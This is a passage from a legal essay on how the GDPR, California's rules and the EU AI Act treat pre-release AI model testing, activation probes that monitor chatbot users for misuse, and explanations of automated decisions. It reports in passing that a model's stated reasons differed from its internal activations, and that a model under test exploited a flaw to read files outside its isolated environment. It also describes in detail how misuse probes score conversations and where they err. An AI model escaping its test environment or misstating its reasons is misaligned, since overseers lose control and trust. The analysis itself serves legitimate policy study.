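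Scientific research has an easier route, because the GDPR presumes it is compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. Recital 159 describes research broadly and includes privately funded work. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the EDPB put guidelines on such research out for consultation in 2026. A study with a stated method and published results has a reasonable claim to this presumption, but routine quality control does not, even if the developer describes it as research.

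### No decision about a person

Even if a safety team processes people's personal data, those people normally have no right to an explanation of the model. Articles 13 to 15 clearly require information about the logic involved only for automated decisions under Article 22. Examining a model before release leads to decisions about the model, such as whether to retrain, restrict or release it. After testing Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, for example, Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners because it could find and exploit security flaws. This disappointed some potential customers, but it was not a decision about them based on their personal data.

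The engineer whose coding session was used in a test is in a similar position. Her employer should tell her about this use, have a legal basis for it and keep the session secure. It does not have to explain to her how Mythos 5 computes its answers, because nobody used those answers to decide anything about her.

One reason this conclusion could be wrong is that the Austrian authority and Metikoš have read Article 15 more broadly. But Metikoš had in mind algorithms that play a crucial part in a human decision, and here there is no decision about the person. The CJEU also based its "genuine right to an explanation" in Dun & Bradstreet on the need to contest a decision, and the engineer has no decision to contest.

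Findings from studying a model before release could matter later, when somebody uses the model to make decisions. Suppose a bank has a language model screen loan applicants and write a reason for each refusal. The bank must explain the procedure it actually applied. Anthropic found cases in which a model's stated reasons differed from what its activations suggested, so the bank should not simply copy the model's reason into the refusal letter. The examination before release could therefore affect what counts as an honest explanation. However, the bank owes the applicant that explanation only once it has made a decision about her, and the developer doesn't owe her one or have to show her its research.

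### Asking for the findings

The best argument against the conclusion relies on the right to access personal data rather than the right to an explanation. Article 15 also gives people access to their own data, whether or not anyone has made a decision about them. If a finding is itself data about a person, she can ask for it.

In one transcript from Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5, a writer swore at the model over mistakes in a draft. The model's visible reasoning described the criticism as fair, but the NLA's output described the writer as manipulative and abusive. Anthropic does not say whether the writer was a real person. If she was, and Anthropic could identify her, that description would be information about her.

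Anthropic could reply that the NLA was describing the model, not the writer. This is partly true, but the CJEU rejected a similar distinction in *Nowak* (2017), the judgment behind the EDPB's test of content, purpose and effect. The court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper are the candidate's personal data, even though they also express the examiner's opinion. The NLA's description resembles such a comment. It may also be false, since NLA output sometimes includes fabricated details, which gives the writer more reason to want to see it and have it corrected or erased.

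She could therefore probably obtain the transcript, any probe scores stored with it and the NLA's description of her. She could not obtain a researcher's general conclusions, or an account of how the NLA works or why the model produced those activations. In *YS and Others* (2014), the CJEU held that a legal analysis in a person's file is not itself personal data, although the facts it contains about that person are. Unlike "this user is abusive", which is a statement about her, "stated and internal reasons differed in this transcript" is an analysis of the model.

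Several rules limit this route further. Under Article 11, a developer that no longer needs to know whose conversation it holds does not have to keep identifying information just to answer requests. If the user supplies details that identify her, such as the text of the conversation, the right applies again. The developer may also withhold material to protect trade secrets or other people, and national law can limit access to research data. But a developer that stores its findings under the user's account number will have difficulty refusing her entire request.

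Anna Keller could make a similar request about direction 4,017. The developer would have to search its labels and stored texts for her name, which is feasible. It would not have to search the weights for every trace of her, which would require methods that do not yet exist. So the right of access to personal data can cover some interpretability findings, even though the right to an explanation does not. A team can avoid most such requests by using invented users and by deleting descriptions of real users after counting them.

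The legal position also changes if the team acts on what it learns about someone. For example, if a researcher finds a real user planning an attack and has that user's account closed, that is a decision about a person. Such decisions are rare in research before release but central to the live monitoring of users.

### Outside assessors

Developers do most of this work, because most methods need a model's weights and activations, and companies usually keep those of their strongest models private. Orgad and colleagues see a tension in this, since safety concerns about these same models motivate much of the research. The methods also require expertise that few outsiders have. Anthropic says it ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself. Outsiders still find things the developer does not report from its own tests. For example, one external partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its isolated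 test environment to read files outside that environment.

Anthropic lets outside assessors test different versions of a model, including versions that have not been trained against giving harmful answers, and considers their results when deciding whether to launch it. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1. Its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research.

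If these assessors see real conversations, their role under data protection law depends on who decides why and how to process the data, even if a contract calls them "processors". In the EDPB's examples, an agency that analyses customer records for a retailer is a processor. An independent institute that receives hospital data is a controller because it sets its own research questions, provided the data count as personal data when the institute holds them.

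| What the assessor does | Likely role |
|---|---|
| Runs a test the developer specified, on data the developer chose | Processor |
| Agrees with the developer on what to study and which conversations to use | Joint controller with the developer |
| Chooses its own questions and data for its own public report | Controller |

An assessor can have different roles in different parts of the same project. For example, METR might begin by checking a result for Anthropic on Anthropic's terms, then notice something odd and search more transcripts for its own report. Its role could change when it starts that search. A contract that let the developer redact the report would not by itself make the assessor a processor, because redaction affects what the public sees, not what the assessor decides to investigate.

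The CJEU has held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data, if it helps decide why and how to process them. An assessor that directs its own investigation would therefore usually be a controller or joint controller, even if the data stayed on the developer's computers.

The role also affects whether the data count as personal. Suppose the developer removes names and account numbers from conversations before sharing them with an assessor, but keeps a key that links them to accounts. If the assessor is a processor, it must treat the data as personal because the developer can still identify the users. If it is independent, the answer depends on whether it could identify the users itself by means it is reasonably likely to use. A contract clause forbidding it to try supports a claim of anonymity but is not enough, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual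 ban as equivalent to a legal one. Free text often identifies its author, so an assessor that reads whole conversations should rarely assume they are anonymous.

The developer has to mention assessors in its privacy notice in either case. In *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the original controller knew when it collected the data, so a developer could not leave assessors out on the ground that they would be unable to recognise anyone. Naming "independent safety assessors" as a category of recipients would usually satisfy the notice duty, but a user who makes an access request can generally ask which organisations received her data.

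## Probes that watch users' conversations with a chatbot

Once a model is public, its developer can use the same activations to check what people are doing with it. This changes the legal position, because an alarm about a conversation can lead to a decision about the user. Probes need so little compute that they can check every conversation, and developers use them to look for requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

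### How a probe raises an alarm

The simplest probe calculates a score for each token:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations for that token, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. To get w·h, the computer multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

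Training on labelled examples adjusts *w* and *b* until harmful requests score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. Suppose there are only three activations, training has produced w = (1.5, −1, 2) and b = −3, and the threshold is 0.9. A question about installing a security update has activations (0.5, 2, 0.5), which gives 0.75 − 2 + 1 − 3 = −3.25 and a score of 0.04. A request for a working computer virus has activations (3, 0.5, 1.5), which gives 4.5 − 0.5 + 3 − 3 = 4 and a score of 0.98, so the probe raises an alarm.

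Real probes use thousands of activations and some refinements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. It averages its results over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd word does not set it off. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all 46 layers of one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model reading the same text would need about 8 billion. The probe needs so little computation because the chatbot has already computed the activations to produce its answer.

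The training labels determine what a probe flags as harmful. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe for the developer Reflection AI on more than a million pieces of conversation, which a language model had labelled according to the company's policy on cyber misuse. An alarm therefore means that a conversation resembles what the policy forbids, which may or may not be a crime.

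### Error rates and cost

Google uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several probe designs on requests related to cyberattacks. The table compares the probe they selected with the other two systems.

| System | Harmless use flagged | Harmful use missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Cunningham and colleagues) | At most 0.05% of real queries | About 1.4% of hostile test exchanges (an earlier probe alone) | About 40 times less than an earlier classifier |
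| Google (Kramár and colleagues) | 0.7% of ordinary prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions | 8.6% of short harmful prompts | Over 10,000 times less than a language model monitor |
| Reflection AI (Alfano and colleagues) | Threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions | 6.9% of harmful passages | 0.6% less output per second, plus one extra processor |

Each team used different test material, so these figures don't show which system is best. Reflection AI's 5% comes from harmless sessions chosen because they are hard to classify, so the rate for ordinary users should be lower.

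Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its two-stage system adds about 1% to computation. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, a small language model trained for this task. The system then combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

False alarms fall mostly on people whose work involves dangerous subjects. Google's probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary prompts. This was partly by choice, because Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as 25 times worse than one on a harmless security question. Anthropic's probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than Anthropic's separate classifiers did. A company can defend such a choice, but it should state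 in its impact assessment which users the errors affect.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A probe that detects 90% of the harmful conversations catches 90. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, that adds about 10,000 false alarms. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 flagged conversations, or 0.9%, are harmful.

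Although the probe in this example is a good one, nearly all its alarms are false because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to 1. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), a consultation draft about online platforms, made the same point about services with many users, where even a low error rate can produce many errors.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, Anthropic's system would refuse 5,000 out of 10 million queries a day. If only 100 of those 10 million queries were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. The real share of harmful queries may well be higher.

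The score can also mislead a reviewer. Suppose the developer trained the toy probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.98 is then about 55 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. But if only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the chance that this request is harmful is about 1 in 1,800. A developer that recorded the user as "98% likely to be misusing the service" would hold inaccurate data about her.

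Human review of every flag would be expensive and intrusive. At five minutes each, 10,090 flags a day would take 841 hours to review, which would require about 105 people working eight-hour shifts. They would read about 10,000 harmless private conversations every day to find 90 harmful ones, and they might well dismiss a harmful one after seeing a hundred false alarms in a row.

A second automatic check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower classifier examines only the flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the others. That leaves 81 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about 45% of the remaining flags are right. Two people could review all 181 in a day, but the system now misses 19 harmful conversations instead of 10.

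This calculation assumes that the two tools make unrelated mistakes, which is too optimistic if both were trained on the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason the combination works well.

False alarms also add up for each user. Someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations a year has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm from the first probe, so a developer that banned people after a single alarm would ban most such users within a year. The second check lowers the chance to about 1%. Waiting for several alarms before acting protects users less than it seems to, because a security professional whose work triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more.

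### One conversation, from score to police report

A hospital IT technician in Lyon asks a chatbot how attackers would use a newly reported flaw in the hospital's remote access software, because she wants to know whether to shut the software down before the weekend. The probe flags her question. She pays for her own account, so the developer is the controller.

| Stage | Main rules | Decision with significant effects? |
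|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Legal basis, notice, impact assessment | No |
| Refusing one answer | Fairness | Rarely |
| Keeping the chat longer | Storage limits, accuracy | Probably not |
| Human review | Restricted access, minimal data | No |
| Suspension or ban | Article 22 if no person is meaningfully involved | Often |
| Report to the police | Legal basis for the disclosure | The effects can be grave, but the police decide what follows |

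#### Scoring

The developer processes personal data as soon as it scores a conversation it can link to a user's account. The likely legal basis is legitimate interest, and a version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists detecting misuse among the company's legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, finalised in November, require the controller to assess whether it can rely on this basis, and to document the assessment, before it starts processing the data.

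A probe helps the developer show that no less intrusive method would work as well, because no person has to read the conversations and the developer can discard scores below the threshold at once. But a probe is also cheap enough to make monitoring every user practical, whereas a developer that had to pay for a second language model might check only a sample. Monitoring everyone counts against the developer when it weighs its interest against users' rights.

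Sensitive data are a bigger difficulty. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, religion and sex lives, and a probe that monitors every conversation processes this information too. The developer therefore needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for sensitive data as well as a legitimate interest. Explicit consent works badly for monitoring that users must not be able to refuse, and the exception for substantial public interest requires a supporting law.

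#### Refusing one answer

The software's refusal to answer is an automatic decision, but it rarely has significant effects. Under WP251, the regulators' guidelines on automated decisions, the test is whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or exclude or discriminate against her. The technician can read the software maker's security notice instead. A refusal might have significant effects if a public service used the chatbot as the only way to apply for a benefit.

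#### Keeping the chat longer

A flag can greatly extend how long the developer keeps a conversation. Anthropic may keep the text of a consumer's chat for up to two years, and the classification scores for up to seven, if its automated systems flag the chat as a violation of its usage policy. It applies the same periods to its commercial products, where it otherwise removes deleted conversations from storage within 30 days.

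These retention periods matter because of false alarms. At 10,000 false alarms a day, a developer that kept every flagged chat for two years would be storing about 7.3 million harmless conversations. If it kept only the chats that a second classifier confirmed, it would be storing 73,000 of them. The GDPR requires a controller to keep personal data no longer than its purpose demands, and there seems to be little reason to keep a chat that a reviewer has cleared.

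If Anthropic deletes the text after two years but keeps the score for five more, neither the user nor the company can check whether the alarm was right. A developer could reduce this problem by deleting the score along with the text, or by recording that a reviewer cleared the user.

Safety monitoring may also override a business customer's earlier arrangement. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept data from its Mythos-class models for 30 days for safety purposes, even for organisations that had arranged for it to retain nothing. Anthropic is these customers' processor for most purposes. But under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides why and how to process data counts as a controller for that processing, so Anthropic could be directly responsible for the monitoring.

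#### Human review

Like Uber's reviewers, the person who checks the flag needs more than a score. Even the flagged sentence would not show that the technician had spent the morning asking how to install hospital updates. To learn that, the reviewer has to read more of the technician's private conversations. A sensible procedure would start with the flagged passage and open earlier chats only if a ban is likely.

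#### Suspension or ban

For most users, the first decision with significant effects is the developer's decision to suspend or close their account. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect, and banning a paying subscriber would fit that example. Someone with a free account also has a contract with the developer, although a court might consider the loss trivial if she can easily use another chatbot. The effect is greater if she loses saved work or a tool she needs for her job.

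If software closes the account without meaningful human involvement, Article 22 applies and the developer needs one of the three exceptions. It could argue that automatic bans are necessary for its contract with users. In the example, two people could review all the cases left after the second check, so this argument would fail for most of those cases. As with Uber, the argument is stronger for a short block that lasts until someone reviews the case.

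The UK is more permissive. According to Rijo, since 5 February 2026 it has allowed significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve special category data. Chats often contain health data, so a British developer could not assume that this rule covers all its bans.

A developer that relies on the contract exception must also let the user contest the ban and have a person reconsider it. Users whose accounts Anthropic has disabled can appeal through an online form. An appeal is most useful if the reviewer took no part in the first decision and reads the conversation afresh.

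#### Report to the police

The developer needs a separate legal basis for passing the technician's data to the police. The EDPB's draft cites a 2023 CJEU judgment on whether Meta could share users' data with the police to prevent, detect and prosecute crimes. The court held that this aim is in principle not a legitimate interest of such a company, because it is unrelated to the company's business. A legal obligation to report would be a proper basis.

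Recital 50 of the GDPR leaves some room for voluntary reports, because it treats telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security, in individual cases, as a legitimate interest. A developer could therefore report a user who appears to be planning a murder, and the GDPR's separate basis for protecting someone's vital interests would also support that report. The developer could not safely send the police every conversation that its probe flags, which in the example would mean about 10,000 reports a day about people who had done nothing wrong.

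### What the rules for online platforms add

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that transmit or store other people's content. It leaves them free to look for illegal content on their own initiative, and under Article 7 they do not lose their protection from liability merely by doing so. The EDPB's final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, explain how data protection law applies to these searches. They are the closest thing to official guidance on scanning users' conversations, although they were written with platforms such as social networks in mind.

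The 2025 draft recommended legitimate interest as the legal basis for voluntary detection. It told companies to consider whether users would expect the monitoring and whether children are involved, and to explain what measures they take. It also warned that Article 22 can apply to the automatic removal of content, including when a person "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation. An impact assessment would probably be compulsory.

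The EDPB received 33 responses, more than half of them from companies and business associations. Some respondents objected to applying Article 22 to automatic removal, while civil society groups wanted clearer limits on surveillance. According to its report on the consultation, the EDPB accepts in the final version that detecting illegal content often requires personal data. It also recognises content moderation as a substantial public interest and treats the DSA's procedures as suitable safeguards under Article 22(2)(b), the exception for automated decisions authorised by law. This makes automatic moderation much easier for platforms to justify.

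How much of this helps a chatbot developer depends on whether the DSA covers its service. A hosting service stores information that a user provides, at the user's request. Saved prompts arguably fit that description, but the chatbot's answers fit it poorly because the developer's own model produces them. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads users' content to the public, which a private chat does not do. A developer that lets users publish their conversations or custom chatbots has a stronger reason to treat that part of its service as a platform.

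The reasoning about legitimate interest applies well to these probes too, since it concerns the GDPR, not the DSA. Protecting people from a cyberattack is as good an interest as protecting them from illegal posts. People expect more privacy in a chat with a machine than in a public post, which counts against the developer when the interests are balanced. But the balance also has to include the harm someone can do with instructions for a weapon without publishing anything, which favours the developer.

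The legal authorisation in Article 22(2)(b) is harder to apply here. A chatbot developer that the DSA does not cover cannot rely on the DSA for that authorisation. Even for a hosting service, the DSA's rules concern user-provided content that is illegal or breaches the service's terms. The technician's question was not illegal, and the developer was worried about what its own model might write in reply. The EDPB's draft also cites a recital stating that the DSA provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes.

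Platform users have procedural rights that a banned chatbot user may lack. A platform may suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. Suspended users can complain, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome. A developer could voluntarily adopt the same procedure, which would make its bans fairer but would not give the developer the legal authorisation.

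### What a banned user can learn

If the developer's software bans the technician without human review, Articles 13 to 15 entitle her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. To explain the ban adequately, the developer might tell her that a program monitors the model's internal signals for requests about attacking computers, that it flagged two of her messages on 3 March, that a second program confirmed the result, and that the company's rule is to close an account after such a confirmation. The developer should also tell her how to appeal.

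Printing the probe's formula would not help her, even though a linear probe is one of the few parts of a modern AI system that anyone can explain exactly. In the toy example, the three activations contribute 4.5, −0.5 and 3 to the sum, and the constant contributes −3. These attributions are exact, but the activations have no names, so she still could not learn why her question looked suspicious.

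The developer can give her a more useful explanation by pointing to the passage that raised the alarm. Alfano and colleagues built their probe to score every token and trained it on labels for separate parts of each conversation, which makes it possible to locate the specific request. The developer could also remove one message, run the conversation again and see whether the alarm disappears. The technician could then reply that she was protecting the hospital's software, and a reviewer could check her earlier messages.

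This explains the alarm well, but it does not show how the language model represents cyberattacks or why the passage raised those activations. The developer would need to study the model's internals to find out whether the probe had learned to detect attacks or only technical vocabulary that attackers and defenders both use. The user has no right to that research, but the developer's duty to process her data fairly and accurately is a reason to do it.

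The developer has good reason to withhold the exact threshold, the weights and the training examples, the same reason Uber had for withholding its fraud thresholds. If the technician challenges this, the authority or a court decides, as with credit scores. A developer may also have to keep a report to the police secret if national law forbids warning a suspect.

If an employee really decided on the ban, the developer no longer has a firm duty to explain the logic, and the technician has only the ordinary right to her data. She can ask for the conversation, the scores and the reviewer's comments about her, but the developer need not explain how the probe works. The DSA, by contrast, requires a hosting service to give reasons whether or not a person decided, including the facts, the rule it relied on, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. A chatbot user outside the DSA can therefore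 be entitled to a worse explanation because a person reviewed her case. A fair developer would give the same reasons in both situations.

### California's rules

California's regulations list the decisions they cover, whereas the GDPR uses a general test. The regulations come from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) and implement the California Consumer Privacy Act. Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025) reports that the state approved them on 23 September 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025), they took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions.

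The duties apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a "significant decision". The CPPA said the rules cover any technology that does this with personal information, in reply to a commenter who worried that companies might avoid the rules by calling their systems AI. A probe that triggers a ban with no human involvement would meet the part of the definition about replacing human decision-making.

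An account ban usually fails the other part. The National Law Review lists decisions about employment, finance, housing and education, and the final text also includes healthcare. Access to a general chatbot is not on the list. If the technician lived in Sacramento, the developer could ban her automatically without owing her any of the new rights. The result might differ for a chatbot account that a university required for enrolment, because closing it could deny her an education. Uber's suspensions would also fall under the rules more easily, since they affected people's work.

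| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Is an automatic chatbot ban covered? | Yes, if its effects are legal or similarly significant | Usually not |
| What must a human reviewer be able to do? | Change the decision, with the competence to judge it | Interpret the output, weigh it with other information, and change the decision |
| What can an affected person demand? | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Notice, an opt-out with exceptions, and access to how the business used the technology |
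| Who decides what stays secret? | The authority or court weighs the interests in each dispute | The regulations name the kinds of information a business may leave out |

California's test for human involvement is clearer than the GDPR's about what reviewers need to know. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that a reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output. For a probe, this should include knowing that a score of 0.98 does not mean a 98% chance of misuse. The GDPR's requirement of competence suggests a similar standard but leaves regulators and courts to work out the details.

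The regulations are also more definite about what a business may keep secret. In its notice and its answers to access requests, a business may leave out trade secrets and information that would compromise its ability to investigate security incidents, resist fraud and other illegal acts, or protect people's physical safety. A developer could use these exceptions to withhold a probe's threshold and weights. But the exceptions cover particular information, so they would not justify an empty answer about a covered decision.

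This gives companies more certainty than the EU's case-by-case balancing, and the narrow list spares them from explaining minor decisions. But people whose serious interests are not on the list are less protected. In Europe, a freelance programmer who loses her main working tool because of a false alarm can argue that the effect on her was significant. In California, she would first have to show that the ban denied her one of the listed opportunities, and losing a tool she uses for work is probably not enough.

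## Who must explain a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act

A bank that refuses someone a loan may be using a scoring system it bought, and that system may run on a model from a third company. The GDPR lets the applicant ask the controller to explain an automated refusal, but it has few rules on what companies further up the chain must tell the bank. The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills part of this gap. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the act as a product safety law that also takes account of individual rights, whereas the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. This is partly why the act mostly requires companies to explain a system to the businesses that buy it. Only Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to have it explained.

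### A refused loan and the companies behind it

Suppose an American developer trains a general-purpose language model, and a company in Munich builds a credit scoring system on it. The system reads an applicant's bank statements for the past three months and produces a risk score from 0 to 100. A bank in Lille buys the system and automatically refuses anyone who scores above 60, including one applicant who scores 68.

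The act imposes its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include those for the purposes listed in its Annex III. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education, law enforcement and border control as examples. The scoring company is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, and the bank is its deployer. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The act applies to the developer wherever it is based, because it covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market (text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

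*Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the scoring company to make its system "sufficiently transparent" for the bank "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The company must also supply instructions for use. According to Günther and colleagues' summary, these must cover, where applicable, the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output and the information the bank needs to interpret that output. The instructions describe the system in general, so the bank cannot use them to find out why this applicant scored 68 unless the system itself generates explanations.

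The bank must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is in use. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that deployers of credit scoring systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The bank needs a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR too, for which Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to use the provider's Article 13 information. If the applicant asks for an explanation, the bank must give it. Article 86 gives her no right to one from the scoring company or the developer.

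These roles can change. If the bank had set up a general chatbot to score applicants, Article 25 would make the bank the provider of a high-risk system, because it would have given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. The bank would then have to meet the provider's requirements without help from a scoring company.

A credit agency that keeps its software and sells only the scores is harder to classify. Because the agency uses the AI system itself, it may be both provider and deployer. But Article 86 covers a decision by the deployer, and the bank, not the agency, refuses the loan. The applicant could argue that the score is itself a decision, as the CJEU held under the GDPR. If that argument failed, she might have no right under Article 86 against either company.

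### When the bank cannot look inside the model

The bank in Lille has the scoring software but cannot access the language model's activations, which stay on the developer's servers. It can still learn a lot by changing the inputs.

The applicant's statements show payments to 60 different recipients. The bank runs the system again 60 times, leaving out a different recipient each time. Most changes barely affect the score, but without her payments to "Lucky Star" it falls from 68 to 54. A bank employee looks up the name and finds that it is a restaurant. When the employee changes the name to "Lucky Star Restaurant" and leaves the payments in, the score is 55. The model had probably treated the restaurant as a casino. The bank can now explain the refusal and correct it, although nobody has examined the model's internals.

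This works only if the contract allows the bank to rerun the system and the same version is still available. Suppose the developer replaces its model in May and the applicant asks for an explanation in June. The new version gives her 58, which would have been a pass. The bank can't use this version to explain the refusal, because the GDPR requires an explanation of the procedure the bank actually applied. The bank should either run these tests when it makes each decision or require the scoring company to keep old versions available. If the model's output is partly random, the bank also needs to run each test several times to distinguish the effect of a change from chance.

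Some faults may require examining the model's internals. If the model treats many foreign-sounding business names as suspicious, testing one applicant's statements could reveal a few examples but not how far the pattern extends. The developer could look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to this pattern and check whether switching it off changes the scores. The bank can't do this, and neither can the scoring company if it only rents the model over the internet.

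The bank's legal right to the scoring company's help depends on how the bank uses the system. If the company runs the system on the bank's behalf, it is a processor, and Article 28 of the GDPR requires their contract to oblige the company to help the bank answer people's requests. If the bank runs the software on its own servers and the company never handles applicants' data, that duty does not apply. The bank then depends on Article 13 of the AI Act and on whatever else it negotiated.

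Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the act. Under the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, breaches of this duty can lead to fines. A scoring company could use the duty to press the model developer for technical help, but it does not oblige the developer to give the bank access to its model.

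A data protection authority that takes up the applicant's complaint faces a similar obstacle, because the GDPR lets it demand information from controllers and processors, and the developer may be neither. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, bodies that enforce fundamental rights law can ask the authority supervising AI products for documentation produced under the act, and that authority must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. This would help the data protection authority get the scoring company's documentation, but not an analysis of the model if nobody had done one.

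These difficulties don't excuse the bank. The CJEU has rejected complexity as a reason for giving no explanation, and buying the system from another company is no better a reason. If a bank can't get enough information or testing rights to explain automatic refusals, it should not use the system to make them.

### Two rights to an explanation

Under the AI Act, a deployer must give an affected person who asks "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and explain "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, *Article 86*). This duty resembles the GDPR's requirement to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", but it applies under different conditions.

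| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision with such effects, based on the output of an Annex III system, that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Human involvement | Meaningful involvement normally removes the firm right | The right can apply even if a person made the decision |
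| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the expected consequences | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer |
| Software covered | Any software that processes personal data | AI systems only |

The most important difference between the GDPR and Article 86 is how they treat human involvement. Suppose a self-employed plumber applies for a loan to buy a van. A loan officer reads his tax returns, interviews him, looks at the AI system's score and refuses the loan. If the score was only one of several considerations, the decision was not solely automated, so the GDPR gives him no firm right to an explanation of the logic. Article 86 does not require the AI system's output to be the only basis for the decision, so he could ask the bank what part the score played.

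The bank might answer that the officer did not base the decision on the score. Article 86 does not specify how much influence is enough, and someone outside the bank can hardly check how much the score mattered. A record of the officer's assessment before and after seeing the score would be good evidence. If she had written "probably approve" before seeing it and refused afterwards, the bank would find it hard to deny that the score influenced her.

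The same difference could help drivers like the one Uber interviewed before removing him. He had no right to an explanation under the GDPR because a person had been meaningfully involved. Annex III also covers systems that companies use to manage workers, so a driver in his position might now rely on Article 86. But unlike the GDPR, Article 86 applies only to AI systems, and a recital excludes software that merely executes rules written by people. Uber's fraud checks used dozens of rules, so whether they count as AI would depend on whether people wrote those rules or a model learned them from data.

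Article 86 also excludes some systems completely. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. EU or national law can create further exceptions.

People can do less with an explanation under Article 86 than with one under the GDPR, because Article 86 does not itself give them a right to contest a decision or have a person reconsider it. The plumber would need to find that right in another law, such as one against discrimination. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

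### What the CJEU left for Article 86

Article 86(3) limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not "otherwise" provide it, so a broader GDPR right leaves less for Article 86 to cover. The CJEU's 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet therefore affected the AI Act, although the case concerned only the GDPR.

In *Right to explanation*, Radtke argues that the GDPR already requires a comprehensive explanation of AI-based decisions. He relies partly on an earlier CJEU judgment, *Österreichische Post*, which distinguished the general notices under Articles 13 and 14 from the specific answer a person can request under Article 15. A request would add little if the answer only repeated the notice. The 2025 judgment confirmed his view that the answer must address the decision at hand. He thinks such an answer covers most of what Article 86 calls the procedure and main elements of the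 decision.

Radtke thinks Article 86's right to an explanation of the AI system's role could still matter, particularly where several systems interact. For example, a bank might use one system to read an applicant's payslips and another to calculate her score. If the first system misreads a monthly income of 2,700 euros as 2,100, the GDPR lets her see the wrong figure and learn that it lowered her score. An explanation of each system's role could also show her which system made the error. Radtke suggests this information could help people use other rights, such as the right to bring a product liability claim.

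He probably underestimates how much Article 86 adds. He considers the two provisions nearly the same in scope because almost any decision about a person involves processing their personal data. That is true, but the firmly established GDPR right also requires the decision to be solely automated. The plumber's case involves personal data but not a solely automated decision. The CJEU's ruling on credit scores narrows the gap between the provisions for lenders that draw strongly on a score. Article 86 is most useful where the score mattered but was not decisive.

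Laws other than the GDPR can also displace Article 86. As Górski pointed out, the Consumer Credit Directive already provides for an explanation whenever a consumer's assessment involved automated processing. The applicant in Lille would therefore have little use for Article 86 if she wanted a consumer loan. The directive would not cover the plumber, because he is borrowing for his business. Outside lending, Article 86 could help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after looking at an AI ranking.

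### When the rules apply

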